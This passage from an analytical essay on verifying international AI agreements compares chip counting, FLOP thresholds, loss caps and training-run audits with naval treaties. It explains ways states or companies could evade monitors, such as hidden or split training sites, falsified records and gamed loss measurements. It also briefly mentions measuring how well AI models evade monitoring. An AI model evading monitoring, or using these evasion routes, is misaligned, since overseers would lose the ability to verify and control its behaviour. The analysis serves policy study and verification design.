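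Finding every data centre in a country is also harder than recognising one in a photograph. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 200 large data centres and 100,000 other large buildings. A program that recognises every data centre but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other buildings will produce 1,200 candidates, 1,000 of them false alarms. Analysts would have to check each candidate by other means. Lowering the size limit adds work, because there are more small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

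All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if somebody is, monitors could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

Whether sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents matter depends on what an agreement is meant to prevent. Matching Colossus 2 would take nearly 150 of them, and a government would be unlikely to keep them all secret. But a smaller amount of computing might be enough to break a strict treaty.

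The limit also moves, because what a satellite can detect depends on a site's electrical power, and each megawatt supports more computing every year. The record for computing power at a single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year, which implies that computing per megawatt has risen by about 43 per cent a year. If that continued, in two years a 10-megawatt site would hold twice as many H100-equivalents and look the same from above.

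### The same chips for customers and training

The fifth premise fails completely for both chips and data centres. Companies use AI chips both to train models and to run the finished models for customers, which is called inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly in 2025 between inference and R&D, which includes training. A larger share had gone to R&D in 2024, and the balance changed without anyone rebuilding chips or data centres.

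At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If half were being used to serve customers, the company could in principle have moved more than 800,000 to training by running different software on them. That is almost twice as many as the largest data centre in the world held at the time. By comparison, even the American navy's quick conversion of the *Long Island* took nearly three months.

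There are obstacles to converting all of the chips that serve customers to training at once. A large training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and chips scattered over many sites for customers' convenience may not have these connections. Customers would also notice if their service stopped. But a company with a large, well-connected site could convert part of it without any change that customers would notice or a satellite could detect.

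The same chip in the same building can help an airline answer its customers or an air force plan its operations. Vaynman and Volpe's scores for distinguishability and integration put semiconductors in the "dead zone", but those scores cover a very broad category of components rather than weapons, including the chips in washing machines and cars. AI chips are a small and expensive part of that category, with few makers and few large buyers, so they are much easier to tell from other chips. That helps a monitor count them, but it doesn't help the monitor tell which ones are for military use.

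Integration is harder to dismiss. Google and Meta use AI chips to choose advertisements and rank content, as well as to develop models. An inspector in one of their data centres could learn a good deal about business unrelated to the treaty.

### Is "count-and-cap" a category error?

Dodge and Hochberg draw the strongest conclusion from all this. Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. In their view AI is a general-purpose ability, and countries compete over what goes into it: chips, factories, talent and energy. A model that writes a legal brief in the morning can draft a fraudulent email at noon, and nothing in any inventory changes. (In a note, they say that Anthropic's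 model Claude largely wrote the section of their article that contains this argument, working from a conversation with one of them, and that they edited it.)

They are right about models. An observer could tell what a battleship was for by looking at her guns, but counting data centres won't show what an AI is for. However, most of the proposals they reject would count chips, as SALT I counted launchers, rather than AI itself. Whether that works depends on how closely chips track what the treaty is meant to limit and whether anyone can find them, which are practical questions rather than logical ones.

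Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also requires tracking chips. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced hardware, access to it through the cloud, and even "the chips already in the wild". No government could do that without knowing where the chips are and who is using them. They cite the Singapore case as evidence that current controls leak badly, but such leaks are as much a problem for their policy as for a treaty.

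A treaty differs from export controls because it needs the cooperation of the rival, rather than that of allies and suppliers. Dodge and Hochberg expect American courts to make American companies obey an agreement, and the Chinese government to make sure that Chinese companies do not obey it. This political argument would also apply to a weapon that was easy to count, but it has more force for AI. Attachés could settle the number of Japan's battleships, but satellites and company accounts would not settle whether Chinese companies were complying.

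In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from the same distrust but reach the opposite conclusion. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop its development. Members would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

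That limit is 625 times lower than the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. The stock at the end of 2025 would have made more than 1.2 million groups of 16. Scher and colleagues would therefore combine intelligence work with compulsory reporting, supply-chain records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, rather than rely on seeing chips from outside. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and because developing the most advanced models takes thousands of them.

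Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose several overlapping layers of verification. By Koopmanschap and Barten's classification, the proposal would also track production, keep a register of locations and allow inspections, and it would add cameras and monitoring devices on and beside the chips. Unlike Scher and colleagues, Baker and colleagues do not call for moving all the chips into monitored facilities. Both proposals include ways of checking what the chips compute, because the same chips can do permitted or forbidden work and counting them is only a start.

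These directly answer the charge that nobody can inspect AI, but they lose the convenience of the battleship treaty, which did without inspectors. A chip agreement of this kind would put inspectors permanently inside some of the most valuable and secret buildings in both countries. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist and that their plan risks leaking sensitive information.

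Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic, but a similar reservation applies to their findings. They expect that a coalition could track new chips and control the ones it knows about, and that enforcement would fail first at hidden sites. They consider only whether the technical measures would work once in place, not how the United States would confirm that China was enforcing the rules on its own companies, or how China would check the United States.

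## Counting training runs and model weights

Most proposals for an AI agreement would limit what countries do with their chips as well as how many they have. The usual unit is the training run, the computation that produces or improves a model. The agreement would require developers to get permission for runs above a certain number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and forbid runs above a higher number, much as the naval treaties forbade ships above a certain tonnage.

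### What a training run is

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Pretraining, the first stage of training, starts with random numbers. A program feeds the model trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and has it predict each one from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the program adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next predictions. After weeks or months, the developer has a file of numbers it can use.

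A battleship stayed in service for twenty years or more, so an attaché who missed it one month could see it the next. When a training run ends, the chips move to other work and the building looks the same as before. Only the weights file and the developer's records remain, so a monitor has to detect the run while it is happening or rely on those records. At the invented discovery rate used earlier for warships, a rival would have a 5 per cent chance of finding a one-month run, against 84 per cent for a battleship.

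There are two common ways to estimate a run's size. The first needs only the number of active parameters, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*:

FLOP = 6 × *N* × *D*

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the small AI company Magic, explains the factor of 6. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, adding four for a total of six. *N* counts only active parameters because many recent models use just a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

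This works well for models whose developers publish the weights. Magic downloaded several such models, added up the sizes of their parts to find *N*, and took *D* from the developers' reports. It is no help to an outsider when a developer keeps both numbers secret. The second method starts from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. If time spent waiting for data holds the chips to 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, 10,000 H100s do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days.

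From outside, an observer can estimate only the number and type of chips. The observer can't tell whether the chips achieve 30 or 50 per cent of their peak, whether they train on 8-bit numbers, or whether they spend half the month on something else. A calculation based on the chips therefore gives an upper limit on how much training a site could have done. A naval attaché who had seen a shipyard but no ships would have been in a similar position.

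### Where proposals draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten found that four of the eight proposals they compared would make training illegal above a set amount of compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), set it at 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025) and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) both set it at 10²⁷ FLOP and would require licences from 10²⁵ FLOP.

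The strictest ban sets a limit a thousand times lower than the most lenient one. If the naval powers had disagreed this much, one delegation might have proposed a maximum of 35,000 tons for a battleship and another 35 tons. Scher and colleagues say the right limit is uncertain because nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. They set their limit low because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

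The table shows how long a run of each size would take at 40 per cent of peak speed. The last column treats Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, as 1,475,000 H100s.

| Ban above | Proposed by | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 29 days | 3 days | 28 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 9.5 months | 29 days | 5 hours |
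| 10²⁷ FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 79 years | 8 years | 20 days |

Satellites could do much to enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because they can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s, and a smaller site would take more than eight years to break the limit. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is much harder to enforce. A site with 1,000 H100s could reach it in a month, and satellites may well miss a building that size. The largest data centres could reach it in half an hour, between jobs for customers, so a monitor would also have to know what they were doing almost minute by minute.

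Scher and colleagues propose that nobody may keep more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. This limit fits their ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP fairly well, since 16 chips would need about five years to reach that total. It fits less well with their requirement that any run above 10²² FLOP be approved, because the same chips could reach that total in 18 days.

Two of the proposals also limit computing speed. Miotti and colleagues would forbid more than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and Aguirre more than 10²⁰, which correspond to the peak speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. If such a rule applied to a whole site, it would limit a building, which an outsider can find, instead of a training run inside it. But the Colossus 2 data center is already at about 150 times the lower limit and 15 times the higher one.

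### Whether there is a gap between runs

The capital-ship definition worked in 1922 because a wide gap in weight separated the newest cruisers from the battleships then being built. Training runs have no comparable gap. Magic gives these estimates for four models with published weights:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.9 billion | 33 trillion | 9.67 × 10²⁴ |
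| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55.0 billion | 20 trillion | 6.60 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 31.7 billion | 15.5 trillion | 2.95 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.3 billion | 32 trillion | 2.55 × 10²⁴ |

Scher and colleagues put two other models at about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and three of Magic's runs lie between 1.6 and 3.9 × 10²⁴. None of these nine runs is more than 1.5 times as large as the next smaller one. By contrast, the battleships under construction in 1921 were at least three times as heavy as the largest modern cruisers. Nine runs are a small sample, and the leading American companies do not publish the figures for their largest models. But a developer can stop a run after any number of tokens, so nothing about the technology would prevent runs of sizes that fall within a gap.

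DeepSeek V4 Pro is also 3 per cent below the 10²⁵ line. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in a passage, which Magic describes as a minority of the total. Counting either that work or the model's later training could easily put the model over the line. A ban at 10²⁵ would therefore need rules as detailed as those for standard displacement, and developers would have the same reason as cruiser designers to build right up to the limit.

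The rules would also have to define when one run ends and another begins. A developer could train a model to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, save it, and call the next month's training a new run. Adding up all the computation in a model's history would address this, but developers also use old models to write training data for new ones, and it is not clear how much of an old model's computation should count toward the new model's total.

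### Why the same number of FLOP buys more each year

The more serious problem is that developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computation. In September 2026 Magic matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation, for about half a million dollars. The run took 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a sixth of the amount that Scher and colleagues would ban. At the speed assumed above, 160 H100s could complete it in a month.

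Magic compared how well the models predicted text they had not seen. By that measure, its advantage over DeepSeek's model ranged from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. But predicting text well did not make the small Magic model as useful as DeepSeek's. After a little further training, it solved 31 per cent of a set of difficult competition problems, compared with 65 per cent for the finished DeepSeek model, which had probably had far more of that training. A Magic model with ten times the small model's pretraining solved 72 per cent, with a sixth of the pretraining used for DeepSeek's.

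Warships of a fixed tonnage also improved, but more slowly. The 35,000-ton battleships that the United States designed in the 1930s were about five knots faster than those Britain designed under the same limit in 1922. If training became three times as efficient each year, an invented but moderate figure, the threshold for a ban would have to fall from 10²⁵ FLOP to about 1.2 × 10²³ after four years to keep forbidding models of the same ability. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, which a few people can do with pen, paper and a small number of chips.

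A cap on computation might slow this research down. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. His hypothetical example is a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Under a strict cap, developers couldn't benefit fully from such improvements or easily discover which ones would work at scale. But Magic's gains show that plenty of improvement is possible well below 10²⁵ FLOP.

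Developers can also improve a model after pretraining through further training, called post-training. This relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the program strengthens whatever led to good answers. According to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from one larger model. The article attributes nearly all of the company's progress in that period to post-training and to models that reason at length before answering.

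A treaty can count post-training too, and Scher and colleagues propose a separate ban on post-training that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. But much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempted answers, and chips do almost the same work when they answer a customer. To tell the two apart, a monitor would need to know whether the developer later used the answers for training.

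The last source of improvement is computation at the time of use, which a training threshold does not count. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third as many as training on one. Once DeepSeek V4 Pro has generated 99 trillion tokens, three times the number in its pretraining, using it will have taken as much computation as training it did.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time developers began using more computation to produce answers, more reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning. These changes came within a few months of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. One of Epoch's four measures did not speed up. It uses a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had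 already warned that laws in America, Europe and China largely assumed that AI would become more capable through more pretraining.

Developers can also divide a run among several sites. Ten sites of 1,000 H100s could together reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, and satellites might miss all of them. The sites would spend most of their time waiting if they exchanged model updates after every step, but newer methods exchange updates much less often. Even if the sites lost 30 per cent of their speed, the run would take only 41 days. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such methods, together with faster chips, to make any given threshold harder to enforce.

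### Limiting loss instead of computation

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers instead compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A related figure, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is guessing between. Developers would agree on a limit and not train models that predict better than it allows until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Loss has a clear advantage over FLOP as a unit because it falls whether a developer uses more chips or better methods.

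Pachocki also published the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2 per cent a year at first and then by 14 per cent a year.

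More computation alone would not normally produce such a change, because its benefits diminish. In Magic's tests on private code, four models, each with at least ten times the computation of the one before, had losses of 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194. The last increase in computation reduced the loss by less than half as much as the one before it. So a sudden steepening suggests either a very large increase in computation, which a FLOP threshold would catch, or better methods, which it would miss.

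gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that both happened at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and began using computing power that it already had. On this account part of the jump was catching up and will not recur. The author does not claim to know that this is right, but thinks it should be the default explanation. The published losses cannot settle the question, because they do not say how much computation each model used.

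The measurements are also open to doubt. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of test text is small. Ord has also pointed out that recent models train more on code, which would make them look better in a test on code. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that the choice of text made little difference for 19 models with published weights.

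Ivanov's main finding is that capability among those 19 models rose by 6.9 points a year on an index that combines many tests, even after he adjusted for differences in loss. The best models with published weights were improving by 13.3 points a year. If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

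Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also fears that companies would respond to a cap by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make AI behave in ways nobody intended.

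A developer could also make its loss look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it treats every word with a Z as impossible, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. A false loss leaves no physical evidence for outsiders to find, whereas a navy that cheated on tonnage still had a heavier ship, which someone might discover in a dockyard, as happened with the *Gorizia*.

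Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, because they think a slower pace would be valuable and companies could correct the standard as they went along. Kaplan would also measure what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures are closer than FLOP to what people are worried about. But all of them require the developer's help, so a government that distrusted a rival's companies would need access to their models.

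### Checking a declared run

If a developer reports a training run and allows inspection, inspectors can check the report by repeating part of the training. Koopmanschap and Barten credit the basic method to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, the developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals and records the data and code used in between. An inspector picks one interval, starts from the weights saved at its beginning, repeats the recorded steps and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy.

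The inspector can check a run by repeating a random sample of its intervals. Suppose the run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 50, for example by training on different data from what it recorded. If the inspector re-runs 60 intervals at random, the chance of picking at least one false interval is about 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95 per cent, using 6 per cent of the original computation. If only one interval is false, the chance of picking it is 6 per cent. Like the Admiralty's attachés, the inspector would catch large deceptions much more reliably than small ones.

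Baker and colleagues describe what else a full system would need. The data and weights are among a company's most valuable secrets, so inspectors would repeat the work on a small cluster of chips that both sides had secured. The system would also have to detect data and code designed to fool the check. Power meters and other sensors would estimate how much computing the whole site had done, and inspectors could compare that total with the declared work to make sure the records were complete.

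This accounting depends on knowing how efficiently the chips ran. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s declares 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a 29-day period. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak, the declaration omits 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for a run twice the size of Scher and colleagues' limit, but if they ran at 32 per cent, it omits nothing. Baker and colleagues list estimating this efficiency among the problems researchers still have to solve. They expect that states could eventually be confident in such checks, but say that a determined government could probably get around the technical ones today.

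A simpler proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026), does not use the training run as a unit. Each company would log all its computing by purpose and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, after an outside audit. In the paper's example, a company that slowed down would cut the share going to research on more capable AI from 66 to 20 per cent. Dean and Larsen say the basic version would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

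That would be accurate enough to show whether a company had moved most of its computing to other work, but not to enforce a fixed threshold, because six per cent of Colossus 2 is about 88,500 H100s. Those could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three days.

None of these methods reveals a run at an undeclared site, and a government that wanted to hide a run would not declare it. Baker and colleagues treat finding such runs as a separate task that relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. They also confine their study to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could finish in 29 days, is too small and too short to be covered.

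### Why copies cannot be counted

All this computation produces a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can send those 8 trillion bits in about 13 minutes. The sender keeps the original, so there are then two identical models. Listing the *Mutsu* by name would have been pointless if Japan could have copied her as easily.

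Companies routinely make copies of their models. Suppose running one copy of this model takes 16 H100s, because a single chip has far too little memory. A company that used 800,000 H100s to serve its customers would then be running 50,000 copies, besides its backups. It would start and stop copies as demand changed, so even the company would have no fixed number to report.

Models are much easier to count than copies. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they name them and release them publicly. An agreement could list the permitted models as the Washington treaty listed ships. Scher and colleagues propose something similar, which would stop the training of more powerful models but let people keep using current ones.

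Such a list would still need rules about what counts as a separate model, because a developer can make several products from one pretrained model, and anybody with the weights can modify them. Outsiders also rely on developers to tell them which models exist. The graph that OpenAI published in November included an unreleased internal model. If a developer kept such a model secret, a rival government might have to discover it through spies or a leak from an employee.

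The treaty's other main provision, scrapping, would have no reliable equivalent for model weights. The naval powers could watch a ship being broken up, but a government that watched a company erase a model's weights would still not know whether another copy existed.

A copy of a model's weights is of little use without chips to run it on. Ivanov had to leave DeepSeek V4 Pro out of his study because it did not fit on his machine. Chip controls can therefore limit how many copies of the largest models anyone runs, though not how many they keep. This limit weakens as chips improve and as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models.

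### Published, stolen and imitated models

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Publication makes a model easy to measure, as Magic's exact parameter counts show, but no one can then know how many copies exist or who has them. A developer that later takes down its own copy cannot remove the ones other people have saved.

A secret model is hard to recall once it has been stolen, and the owner may not notice the theft because it still has its own copy. A company can slow theft by restricting how fast data leaves its buildings. At 10 megabits per second, a terabyte would take more than nine days to send. But an insider could carry out a drive. Training methods are even easier to steal than weights, since a short document or a researcher's memory may be enough. Larsen and colleagues worry that, under the cap on loss, companies would go on discovering better methods that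 they were not allowed to use, and that these could leak to somebody who had not agreed to the cap.

A developer can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, it collects the model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Microsoft AI (2026), which says it developed MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation, describes imitated intelligence as faster to acquire but harder to steer. The imitator may need much less computation than the original developer, so its training run could stay below a threshold that the original run exceeded. The imitator copies no files, and to outsiders it may look like any other customer.

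Governments can control access to a model much more easily while its weights are secret. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Customers reached the models through Anthropic's own service, so the government only had to order one American company to act and did not need to find any copies. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would not have affected copies that other people already had.

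The models were available again on 1 July, 19 days later, whereas Japan needed about three years to put back what it had removed from the *Hiei*. A withdrawn model is still complete, so its owner can restart it as soon as it has permission. The episode is good evidence that a government can control its own companies' services, but little evidence about whether one government could check that another had shut a model down, because the company could have kept using a withdrawn model internally without its customers knowing.

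China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, on 16 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and provides for simpler licensing of other open-source exports.

The exemption for public technology is practical, because an export licence cannot restrict a file that foreigners have already downloaded. It also suits China, whose companies publish many of the best open models. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The draft would restrict the deployment of certain models on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use the same models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. They could still collect the models' answers for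 distillation, even if the weights never left China.
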